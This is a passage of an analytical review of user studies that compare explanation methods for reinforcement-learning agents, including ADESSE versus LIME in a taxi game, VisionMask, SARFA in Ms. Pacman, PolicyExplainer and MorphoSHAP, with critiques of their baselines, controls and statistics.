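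The heatmap replaces separate maps of requests and taxis with one index of demand and supply. For a cell g with ρ(g) forecast requests and τ(g) available taxis, the index is

φ(g) = η × ρ(g) / τ(g) + (1 − η) × ρ(g) × |G| / Σ ρ(g′) if τ(g) > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where |G| is the number of cells and the sum runs over all of them. The first term is the number of requests per taxi, and the second compares the cell's requests with the city average. The team set η to 0.75, so the first term counts three times as much.

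Suppose the average cell has three forecast requests. A cell at the station with 12 requests and four taxis gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25. A quiet cell with three requests and one taxi has the same number of requests per taxi but gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

The rule for cells without taxis avoids division by zero, but it gives a cell with 12 requests and no taxis an index of 0, the lowest possible value, although a driver would probably like to go there. Cells without taxis may seldom have many requests, but Schleibaum and colleagues don't report how often they do.

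The index also doesn't depend on the policy. The researchers based it on a ratio that is common in the taxi market, and the colours show market conditions rather than how much those conditions influenced the agent. If the policy ignored rival taxis, the heatmap would look the same, whereas a LIME map of the rival taxis should be blank.

The arrows do come from the policy. For every cell, the program pretends that the taxi is there, leaves everything else in the state unchanged, and draws the move with the highest Q-value. The shade of the arrow shows how much the choice of move matters in that cell. The program takes the importance score I(g) from the original HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, the highest Q-value minus the lowest, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

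δ(g) = (I(g) − min I) / (max I − min I),

with the minimum and maximum taken over the whole grid. If importance ranges from 1 to 9 across the city, a cell with an importance of 5 gets a medium grey. Because the program rescales at every step, the darkest arrow is equally dark when a wrong move would be costly and when all moves are nearly equal.

The arrows can also mislead a driver who plans ahead. In one example from Schleibaum and colleagues, the labelled route runs from the taxi's current cell through five more, which would take 50 minutes to drive. But every arrow is based on the current forecast and where the other taxis are now. By the time the driver reaches the third or fourth cell, the agent may advise something else.

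Schleibaum and colleagues classify the list as a local explanation, and the heatmap and arrows as global ones. Their study therefore compares a local explanation with a largely global one that shows what the agent would advise in 400 positions.

The team also applied ADESSE to an agent that directs an aircraft fighting a forest fire. This required a different index. For a cell with fuel level θ(g) and predicted fire risk μ(g), both between 0 and 1, it is

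φ(g) = −θ(g) × μ(g) if the cell is burning, and (1 − θ(g)) × (1 − μ(g)) otherwise.

A burning cell with a fuel level of 0.8 and a risk of 0.9 gets −0.72, while a cell with the same values that isn't burning gets 0.02. Someone who knows the task has to devise such an index for each new application. LIME doesn't need one, which is one reason researchers so often choose it as a baseline.

### Size and speed

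The table shows the size of each explanation and the average time to generate it on a laptop, over ten runs.

| Task and grid | Size, LIME | Size, ADESSE | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, ADESSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 10 × 10 | 710 | 240 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Taxi, 20 × 20 | 2,810 | 840 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Taxi, 40 × 40 | 11,210 | 3,240 | 18.3 | 5.9 |
| Taxi, 80 × 80 | 44,810 | 12,840 | 41.2 | 25.5 |
| Wildfire, 10 × 10 | 300 | 240 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
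| Wildfire, 20 × 20 | 1,200 | 840 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Wildfire, 40 × 40 | 4,800 | 3,240 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Wildfire, 80 × 80 | 19,200 | 12,840 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

ADESSE produced smaller explanations than LIME in every case, and produced them faster. On the 20-by-20 grid from the user study, its explanation was less than a third the size of LIME's and took about an eighth of the time.

Neither the article nor its appendix explains what the sizes measure, but the figures fit simple formulas exactly. In the taxi task, LIME's size is 7|G| + 10 and ADESSE's is 2|G| + 40. In the wildfire task, LIME's size is 3|G| and ADESSE's is again 2|G| + 40. The sizes therefore seem to be counts of values, most of them counted once per cell.

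LIME's formula has seven values per cell, but players saw five maps. This may be because the forecasting network has seven inputs that differ between cells, two of which are coordinates that the maps could have left out. That is only a guess, because it would leave no map for the available taxis, and the network has 13 inputs for the whole city, not ten.

The reported sizes probably exaggerate the difference that players saw. LIME's five 400-cell maps contain 2,000 coloured squares in total. ADESSE's picture contains 1,200 values (400 colours, 400 arrow directions and 400 shades of grey), plus a short list when the player opens one. By this count, LIME's explanation was about 1.7 times as large as ADESSE's, compared with 3.3 times in the table.

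Neither count measures reading effort well. People see a heatmap as a few bright and dark areas and don't read 400 values one by one. But they do have to look at each of the five maps, remember it and work out how it relates to the others. If LIME's explanation was overwhelming, the number of maps is a more likely cause than the number of values.

ADESSE is eight times as fast as LIME on the smallest taxi grid, but this advantage shrinks as the city grows, and on the largest grid it is only 1.6 times as fast. This is probably because ADESSE has to run the policy once for every cell to draw the arrows. Schleibaum and colleagues write that ADESSE needs only "a few seconds" for all their models, but it takes 25.5 seconds on the largest grid. Either method would be fast enough in a real taxi, where the agent gives new advice every ten minutes.

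### Twenty-eight players

In the user study, each participant played a taxi driver for two rounds, each with 12 steps that represented two hours of driving. They saw LIME's maps in one round and ADESSE's explanations in the other, and half of them saw LIME's maps first. At every step, the game marked the advised cell in blue, and the player could go there or somewhere else. Players had an incentive to earn as many points as possible.

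The participants were 29 years old on average, 22 of the 28 had a university degree, and 18 lived in Germany. Schleibaum and colleagues say that drivers for services such as Uber represent the demographic group they recruited from, but they don't report whether any participant had worked as a driver.

After each round, participants rated seven statements adapted from the satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues. ADESSE got higher ratings on all seven, and every difference was significant at the 1% level.

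Players also took less time to choose a move with ADESSE, 38.78 on average compared with 52.82 with LIME (p = 0.007). The article doesn't give a unit, but these are presumably seconds.

The total reward averaged 98.18 points with ADESSE and 90.18 with LIME. This 8-point difference is smaller than the 10 points for one passenger, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.0796). The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from 1 point lower with ADESSE to 17 points higher. The abstract nevertheless lists a higher reward among the benefits of ADESSE, and the article describes the hypothesis as partially supported. A real benefit is quite possible, but a larger study would be needed to confirm it.

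The result for time is statistically stronger but has more than one interpretation. On this grid, LIME took 8.7 seconds longer than ADESSE to generate an explanation. If the game generated explanations during play and the clock ran while players waited, this delay would account for more than half of the 14-second difference. Schleibaum and colleagues don't say whether they generated the explanations in advance.

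Players might also have been faster because they followed the advice without much thought. The researchers recorded how often each player followed the advice, and asked players to estimate this, but they report neither result. The appendix mentions a log of every participant's game, which should be enough to calculate the rate.

Following the advice may not have been the best strategy. At 6.85 points per step, the agent would earn about 82 points in 12 steps, which is less than players averaged with either explanation. Players may have improved on the advice by using their own judgement, or the game may have been set at a busier time or in a busier part of the city than the average test case. Without the agent's own score in the same rounds, we can't tell which, or whether a good explanation should have led players to follow the advice more or less often.

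### Was it the number of maps?

Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred ADESSE because it was more succinct and more informative. The experiment varied both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

| | LIME | ADESSE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per step | five | one |
| Colours show | influence on the advice | demand relative to supply |
| Forecast of requests | hidden in the black box | part of the index |
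| Advice in other cells | not shown | an arrow in every cell |
| Later moves | not shown | a projected route |

Most of the differences in the table concern content. Someone who wants to earn money with a taxi can use a map of demand and supply even without understanding the agent or caring about its advice. LIME's maps are much less useful for this, because a bright cell means that the requests there influenced the advice, not that there are many of them.

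The ratings also suggest that content mattered. Participants judged ADESSE more detailed and more complete than LIME, although it was shorter. If they had objected only to the amount of information in LIME's maps, they should have rated those maps at least as complete as ADESSE. This isn't conclusive, because people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything.

Some evidence, however, suggests that length alone could have produced the taxi study's results. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people answered questions with the help of written rules of different lengths. Longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy. The taxi study similarly found clear differences in time and satisfaction but an uncertain difference in reward.

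*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a controlled experiment that separated length from other kinds of complexity. The researchers wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and asked people to use them to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens. Participants had to rely on the rules because they had no prior knowledge of the aliens. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often terms were repeated, and the number of newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of weather and mood that later rules could refer to. New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did.

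These participants used rules, not heatmaps, but the result is a reason to doubt that fewer values always mean less work. ADESSE's index is also a newly defined concept that the player has to learn. Because it merges two maps into one, the player can no longer tell whether a cell has a high value because of many requests or few taxis. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations were important for building accurate mental models.

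Testing whether the number of LIME maps affects how well players do in the taxi game would require varying that number. One group could see all five maps and another only the map with the strongest influences. If the second group did as well as players with ADESSE, the number of maps would be the likely cause of LIME's weaker results. If it did no better than the first group, the problem would be what the maps show.

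Another option is to apply LIME to the policy alone. Apart from the taxi's position, the policy has only two kinds of input, the forecast requests and the available taxis, so LIME would produce two maps with 800 values in total. By the measure in the size table, this would be slightly smaller than ADESSE's explanation. The five maps therefore result from treating the agent as one black box, which LIME doesn't require. The quality of the maps is also uncertain, because Schleibaum and colleagues don't report how many samples LIME drew or how well its surrogate fitted the agent. With thousands of inputs, LIME's scores could be very noisy, and players might have struggled with even one such map.

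### Did ADESSE help, or did LIME get in the way?

The taxi study had no round without explanations, so players may have done better with ADESSE because it helped them, because LIME's maps distracted them, or both. The strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group without explanations.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, show how much such a group can change the interpretation. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They all practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each. One group saw nothing else. Another also received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The third received empty explanations, which Shymanski and colleagues call placebic, for example that claiming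 at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

A study that compared only useful and empty explanations would have found that the useful ones reduced the error by 0.53 years (p = 0.0025). Compared with no explanation, they reduced it by 0.35 years, which was not quite significant (p = 0.073), although the bonus payments, which depended on the same answers, were significantly higher (p = 0.036). About a third of the apparent benefit arose because people given empty explanations did slightly worse than those given none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same might be true of the 8-point difference between ADESSE and LIME.

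The experiment also gives reason for caution about satisfaction ratings, because people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, within a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). The taxi players did distinguish between the two explanations, perhaps because they each saw both. But ratings can also reflect how well people did at the task. In the Social Security study, people who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). The taxi game showed players their accumulated reward, so a good round could have raised their ratings of the explanation they had just used.

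Analyzing only the first round, when each player had seen just one kind of explanation, would reduce such influences. But it would leave two groups of 14, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Understanding and workload

Time and reward are objective measures, as Gyevnar and Towers recommend, but they measure how well people play with the agent's help, not how well they understand the agent. A player could score well by ignoring the advice and driving to the cell with the best index. The only direct evidence of understanding is the players' own opinion that ADESSE helped them understand how the agent arrives at its advice.

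The usual forward simulation test wouldn't work here, because the arrows show what the agent will advise. Researchers could instead hide the explanation, change the situation (for example, by removing half of the taxis around the station), and ask whether the advice would change. LIME might do comparatively well on this question, since its maps are meant to show which inputs the advice depends on. ADESSE shows how the advice varies with the taxi's position, but not with the number of requests or rival taxis.

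The claim that five maps overwhelm people is about workload, which the study didn't measure with a questionnaire. Players couldn't report too much information through the seven statements either, because Hoffman and colleagues had dropped the item about irrelevant details. The NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, would have measured this. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* used it in a study of Bayesian optimisation and found that people felt they performed better and needed less effort once they had explanations.

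Players also rated ADESSE higher for showing how reliable and trustworthy the agent was, but the researchers did not test whether this trust was justified. They assumed that the agent was rational and not deceptive, and they gave every player advice from the same agent. An explanation that increases trust in a good agent may also increase trust in a bad one. ADESSE could have an advantage because its heatmap is independent of the policy. If the arrows pointed away from the cells with high demand and few taxis, a player might notice that something was wrong. Testing a second agent with a planted flaw, like the one in the Breakout study, would show whether players do notice.

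## Other studies that use LIME, heatmaps or text as the baseline

The taxi study compared two explanations that differed in several ways, so its result has more than one possible cause. Other tests of new explanations have the same problem. The researchers choose a baseline, its settings and how to show it to people, and each choice can change the result.

### Maps that mark almost everything or almost nothing

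VisionMask is a neural network that draws saliency maps for agents that play from screen images. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), Zuo, Khan and colleagues train it separately for each agent, with three aims. If the agent sees only the pixels that the map marks, it should choose the same action as it would from the full screen. If it sees only the other pixels, it should have no preference among its actions. The map should also mark only a small part of the screen.

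Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros. and a driving simulator. Two of the baselines, LIME and RISE, come from work on image classifiers. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the screen and scores each pixel by the agent's average output when that pixel is visible. The researchers judged from example images that LIME's superpixels were too large to pick out specific regions and that RISE marked almost every pixel.

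The researchers' measurements of sparseness support the complaint about RISE. Sparseness is 0% if all pixels have the same score and close to 100% if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. RISE's maps scored between 0.5% and 2%. But the problem is partly how the maps are displayed. Suppose the probability of jumping averages 0.52 when an enemy is visible and 0.50 when a piece of sky is. On a colour scale that starts at 0, the whole screen lights up, while on a scale from 0.50 to 0.52 only the enemy does. RISE's maps did contain useful information, since they beat LIME's in five of the six environments on the insertion test, which, as in the Atari benchmark, restores the most important pixels first.

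The complaint about LIME is harder to reconcile with the numbers. Zuo and colleagues describe LIME's maps as binary, meaning each pixel is either marked or not, so a map's sparseness is the percentage of the screen left unmarked. LIME's average sparseness in Super Mario was 98.3%, which means it marked about 1.7% of the screen. The highest share it marked in any environment was about 20%. LIME's maps usually marked very little, though a superpixel may still have been too large for a small object in the examples.

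LIME gives every superpixel a weight, and a binary map also discards most of that information. If the researchers used these maps in the insertion test, about 98% of the Super Mario screen was reinserted in an arbitrary order. LIME's insertion score for that game, 30.2% compared with 67.6% for VisionMask, would then understate what its weights could achieve.

VisionMask also had an advantage because the researchers tried four ways of filling in hidden pixels for it and kept the one that worked best overall. In Super Mario, its insertion score was 51.7% when hidden pixels were filled with black and 67.5% when they were filled with the game's background. The researchers ran LIME from its published code and report no similar search for it.

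The human study of VisionMask had no baseline. Sixty-three people saw nine game screens with the agent's action and VisionMask's map, and answered yes or no. Over 89% reportedly found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. According to the appendix, however, the question was whether the map was reasonable and matched the participant's own understanding. Participants could answer "yes" to either question about a map that highlights the nearest enemy, even if the agent ignores enemies. Without a baseline or a test of whether participants could predict the agent's actions, the study can't support the abstract's claim that VisionMask significantly improves human understanding.

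### The name of the dangerous object

A baseline can also do worse because it leaves out the one fact people need for the test. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) asked 81 people to predict whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down. The agent was heading for a green square and avoided certain coloured shapes, but participants did not know which ones. Everyone's first prediction was wrong, because the researchers chose the dangerous shapes only after the participant answered. Participants then saw the correct move and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. Only the next two predictions counted.

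The new explanation was a sentence, for example that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. It came from extra models called influence predictors, one for each source of reward, which learn alongside the agent by the rule

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from source c. The rule ignores the sign of the reward, so U_c measures how strongly a source affects a place, whether the source is good or bad. A program averages these values along the agent's route and along the alternative route, then puts the difference into words. Unlike the reward bars in the strategy game, these are not numbers that the agent uses to choose. When the researchers combined the predictors into a choice of action, it matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and more often where the influences were strong.

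One baseline was a heatmap of the highest future reward the agent expected from each cell. It shows how good each position is, not what influenced the decision, so it is not a saliency map. The other baseline gave the average Q-value of each route, for example 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
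|---|---|
| Experiential sentence | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of state values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The abstract reports that people predicted better with the new explanation than with other standard explanations, but only the difference between the new explanation and no explanation was statistically significant.

Even with a larger sample, the cause of such a difference would be unclear. Participants had to know which shapes were dangerous to predict the next move, and only the new explanation identified them. The two Q-values showed that the agent preferred to go up on this map, which participants had just seen for themselves, but gave no information about the next map. A careful reader could notice low values around the blue shapes in the heatmap, but seven of the 19 people who saw it said it was not useful.

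The study could have included another group that read only that the agent avoids blue squares. If that group had done equally well, the comparison of routes would not have helped people beyond naming the object. The influence predictors might still be useful for finding that object automatically, but the study would not have shown that people need the rest of the explanation.

### Text that lists every condition

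*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compares a new interactive display, PolicyExplainer, with a text baseline. Both answer three questions: why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another one, and when it takes a given action. PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree to the policy and draws the relevant rule as a coloured line through ranges of feature values. The baseline uses an earlier method by Hayes and Shah to write sentences that list every condition for an action, and the text was so long that some participants gave up on it.

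Ten computer science graduate students used a display and a text interface to study an agent in a simple taxi game, and were given nine questions for each. All of them rated the display 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, and none rated the text above 5. On questions about why the agent took an action, they averaged 39.7 seconds with the display and 97.8 with the text. On questions about when it takes an action, they averaged 56.2 seconds with the display and 55.8 with the text. The text times exclude questions that students gave up on, so they probably make the text look easier than it was.

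The study measured how quickly participants said they understood an explanation, and nobody checked whether they were right.

It also can't show that pictures are better than text, because the display and the sentences gave different information. Mishra and colleagues expected the sentences to become long and cumbersome even in a simple game, and they designed their own display to avoid showing every condition at once. For questions about when the agent takes an action, the display gave only the three most common rules. Participants could also consult its other panels, which showed things like the agent's route. Four participants said the visual explanations were more succinct. A fairer baseline would have put the same three rules into sentences.

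### Equal areas of a picture

In *MorphoSHAP*, a study of image classifiers, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) controlled how much an explanation showed. Their method computes Shapley values for connected light or dark shapes, such as a clock face, instead of superpixels.

The 43 participants each saw 20 pictures. At first, each picture showed only the part that one of four methods rated as most important. For MorphoSHAP, this was its top-rated shape. For each of the other methods, the program revealed the top-rated pixels until they covered the same area, so no method had the advantage of showing more of the picture. Participants chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole picture with heatmaps from all four methods and chose the one or two that explained it best.

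| Method | Object guessed correctly | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (a gradient method) | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT (a tree of image regions) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (rectangular regions) | 81.6% | not reported |

People strongly preferred MorphoSHAP but identified the object slightly more often with Grad-CAM. The gap was two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with somewhat over 200 trials per method. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves people's ability to identify the object, but the test they cite (p < 0.01) shows only that the four methods do not all perform equally. They also say that their method imposed the lowest cognitive load because people decided fastest with it, but these time differences were not significant.

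The preferences are hard to interpret. The three published shares add up to 100%, although there were four heatmaps and people could choose two. People were also told to avoid heatmaps that highlighted too broad an area, which may have favoured heatmaps with sharp-edged shapes over Grad-CAM's diffuse patches.

Equal areas made the comparison of guesses fairer, but the guesses measured the wrong thing because participants named the object in the picture, not the classifier's output. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, an unfaithful explanation that reveals the animal's face would score higher than a faithful one that reveals the snow, because nobody can tell from snow that the picture contains a wolf.

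LIME was not among the four methods. The most similar method in the article is KernelSHAP with superpixels, which estimates Shapley values with a regression much like LIME's. KernelSHAP was used only in the computer tests.

### The case for and against LIME as a baseline

LIME has practical advantages as a baseline. It is widely known, so comparing a new method with it gives readers a rough idea of how well the new method performs. It works with any agent and needs no training, whereas VisionMask requires a new network for each agent. It is also usually fast enough for an experiment, as it was in the taxi study.

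LIME's output depends on its settings, such as the number of samples, the size of the superpixels and what replaces the hidden parts of the image. A new method that outperforms LIME at its default settings may therefore do worse than a well-tuned LIME. The Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues tuned the superpixels before comparing methods.

In other cases, LIME is answering a different question from the new method. People often want to know why an agent chose one action instead of another, but LIME normally explains one output at a time. Suppose an agent in a platform game jumps instead of running. LIME explains the two Q-values separately and gives these weights:

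| Feature | Q-value of jumping | Q-value of running | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy ahead | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Gap in the ground | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

The maps for both actions highlight the enemy most strongly. But the enemy adds almost the same amount to both values, so the gap is the main reason to jump instead of running. To show this, researchers can apply LIME to the difference between the two Q-values. If they keep the same samples and features, the new weights are exactly the differences in the last column, because least squares is linear in the output it fits. If a contrastive explanation beats ordinary LIME, researchers should therefore also compare it with this version. Otherwise, the study may show only that people do better when an explanation answers the question they have.

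In all four studies above, as in the taxi study, the researchers were testing their own method. This can affect the result even when they act in good faith, because they know their own method best and put more work into it, as the search for VisionMask's fill colour illustrates. They also choose the task, and naturally pick one that shows what their method can do. One simple safeguard is to give competing methods the same budget, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did when they allowed each perturbation method in their computer tests 1,024 samples. An independent team could also set up the baseline, or someone who knows it well could tune it before the study.

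### Controls that would separate the causes

Four controls would help show why people do better with a new explanation than with LIME. The table shows which of them the studies applied to the explanations people saw.

| Study | No explanation | Random explanation | Equal size | Same display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
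| Mishra and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | no | no | yes, for guessing | yes |

A group without explanations shows whether the new method helps people or the baseline hinders them. Researchers could also test random explanations, which look like real ones but have the wrong content. For a saliency map, they could shuffle the scores among the superpixels or use the map from a different state. If people called such maps helpful nearly as often as VisionMask's, the 89% would be weak evidence for VisionMask. In the guessing task, a random patch of equal area would show how much people can recognise from any part of a picture.

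Cutting LIME to equal size means showing only as many of its strongest features as it takes to cover the same area of the screen, or contain the same number of items, as the new explanation. Using the same display means giving both methods the same colours, legend and number of pictures, and using either video or still images for both. If one method has labels such as "dangerous blue obstacles", the other should too.

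Suppose five groups predict an agent's moves, with these results:

| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% |
| Random explanation | 59% |
| LIME with all features | 56% |
| LIME with six features | 66% |
| New method with six features | 70% |

A study that compared only the last group with the full version of LIME would report a gain of 14 points. The other groups show that ten of those points come from LIME's excess features, which left people worse off than having no explanation. At most four points come from a better choice of features, and even those could come from the display if it differs between the methods.

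Such a design needs many participants. If each person makes one prediction, reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy takes about 350 people per group. Asking each person for several predictions reduces that number, but the studies above had only 10 to 81 participants. A team that can run only three groups could keep the ones that see the new method, no explanation, and LIME with the same size and display. Without a random explanation group, the team could still tell whether the new method helps people and whether it adds anything to a well-prepared version of LIME.

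## Ms. Pacman: guessing an agent's goal from a saliency map

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman for different rewards, then asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from explanations of single decisions. People who saw saliency maps made by a method called SARFA did no better than chance, although SARFA maps had helped chess players solve puzzles in an earlier study.

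### One move, several goals

A person can correctly predict an agent's next action without knowing what the action is for. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, illustrates this with a chess move that captures a rook. The capture may gain material, expose the enemy king and prepare a checkmate, and all three explanations can be true at once because they describe effects at different distances into the future. A person who predicts the capture may have understood only the gain in material.

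The Ms. Pacman agents differed only in their rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step |

The energy pills, also called power pills, make ghosts blue and edible. No sensible player would try to lose a life, but the researchers included that goal because people who debug agents also need to recognise behaviour that seems irrational to them.

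The saliency maps explained the decisions of all four agents on each of 20 screens. On nine of the screens, agents with different goals had the same best action, so predicting the move correctly would not have distinguished those agents. The screen alone didn't identify the agent either, because each screen appeared equally often with all four. Guessing would therefore be right 25% of the time.

The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and all but three had played the game before. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

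- a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation;
- a chart of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, with a summary written by the language model GPT-4o;
- a sentence naming the agent's next action;
- a SARFA map for the next action.

Towers had developed the video and the reward chart, both of which cover more than the agent's next action. The chart splits a Q-value by when the rewards are expected, whereas the reward bars in the strategy game split it by type of reward.

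### How SARFA scores a feature

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to address a weakness of the blur method from the Breakout study. The blur method can highlight features that affect the agent's other options but not the action it chose.

SARFA changes one feature, such as a patch of the screen, and recalculates the Q-values. It then converts them into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â in state s is

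P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. If s′ is the altered state, the drop in this share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. A feature that raises or lowers all Q-values equally has a Δp of zero.

For relevance, the program sets the chosen action aside and converts the Q-values of the remaining actions into shares in the same way. It compares these shares before and after the change using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

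K = 1 / (1 + D), S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

A feature scores high if changing it makes the chosen action less attractive compared with the others, without reshuffling the others among themselves.

Suppose Ms. Pacman goes left, and the table shows how three changes to the screen would affect the Q-values.

| Blurred feature | Q left | Q up | Q right | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | |
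| Energy pill on the left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Score display | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ghost on the right | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The saliency map correctly stops highlighting the score display. The ghost gets a lower saliency score than the pill because blurring the ghost mainly makes going right more attractive. But without the ghost, the agent would have gone right, so many people would call the ghost the main reason it went left.

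Like many saliency maps, SARFA's don't show whether the agent is attracted to a feature or avoiding it. A ghost could be highlighted because the agent wants to survive, hunts blue ghosts or wants to lose a life. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA can't show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square in chess, because it works by removing things. In Ms. Pacman, an empty corridor may be just as important.

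### What people guessed

The table shows the share of correct answers for each explanation, overall and by goal. The figures by goal are calculated from the published counts.

| Explanation | Overall | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 41% | 69% | 58% | 45% |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 31% | 32% | 26% | 50% |
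| Next action in words | 28.7% | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 26% | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Only the video led to accuracy well above chance for every goal. The reward chart worked for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, probably because only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. The sentence worked best for the agent whose goal was to survive, but people chose "survive" for 36% of all sentences, which raised their accuracy when that was the correct answer.

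The next table shows how people interpreted the SARFA maps. Each row covers one agent and gives the number of people who chose each goal.

| Agent's real goal | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 27 | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Pills and ghosts | 25 | 21 | 33 | 20 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | 27 | 16 |
| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 25 | 16 |

For every agent, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook one goal for another. They argue that a saliency map works only if people associate a goal with the same features that the network uses for it. If a network trained to lose a life relies on features that people associate with eating dots, people will name the wrong goal.

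This is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. A chi-squared test on the table gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the answers may not have depended on the agent's real goal. People may have learned nothing from the maps and avoided "lose a life" because it seemed an odd goal.

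Several participants wrote that the heatmaps lacked the movement and context that the video provided. That explanation is simpler than low faithfulness, which is not an obvious cause. In the Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues, SARFA was better than the other methods at finding the pixels that distinguished the chosen action in Pac-Man, although the agents there were different.

The video may have helped by showing the agent's behaviour rather than by explaining a decision. The study had no group that watched ordinary clips of play, so it can't show whether finding similar past situations adds anything to just watching the agent. In the earlier Pac-Man study of play summaries, well-chosen clips accounted for most of the benefit and saliency maps added little.

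Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their survey. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, there were only four questions per explanation, and there were no attention checks. The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. Inattention may well have been a problem, since most people spent only three to six minutes on all 16 questions, while almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. But the same people answered the questions about the videos, so inattention alone can't explain why people did so much worse with the maps.

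### Confident and wrong

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After all four questions about an explanation, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers | Share of those that were correct | Understanding (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
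| Predicted rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With SARFA, people felt confident about nearly half of their answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. With the video, confident answers were right more often (57%) than unconfident ones (38%).

The ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the explanations. People said the sentence helped them understand the agent almost as much as the video did, but they identified the goal about half as often with the sentence. The reward chart came second in accuracy but last in every rating. Several participants said the chart was hard to interpret, and people may understand a minus sign in it but still find the rest confusing.

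Towers and colleagues also report that people who were more confident on average were not much more accurate (r = 0.16), but the differences in accuracy may have been due to luck. Each person answered 16 questions, and accuracy on most questions was close to the level of guessing, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in people's scores. The actual scores ranged from 6% to 56%, which is roughly what we would expect if everyone were equally good at the task. In that case, no measure of confidence could have predicted who would do well.

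### Why the maps helped chess players

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 solid club-level chess players, rated between 1600 and 2000. The players tried to solve 15 puzzles, each with either no saliency map or one of three kinds. The agent was Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The researchers measured how much a piece mattered by removing it and having Stockfish evaluate the new position.

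The two rival methods used the same removals but different formulas. Greydanus and colleagues' formula measures changes to all of the agent's options, while Iyer and colleagues' formula measures only how far the chosen move's Q-value falls.

| Display | Puzzles solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
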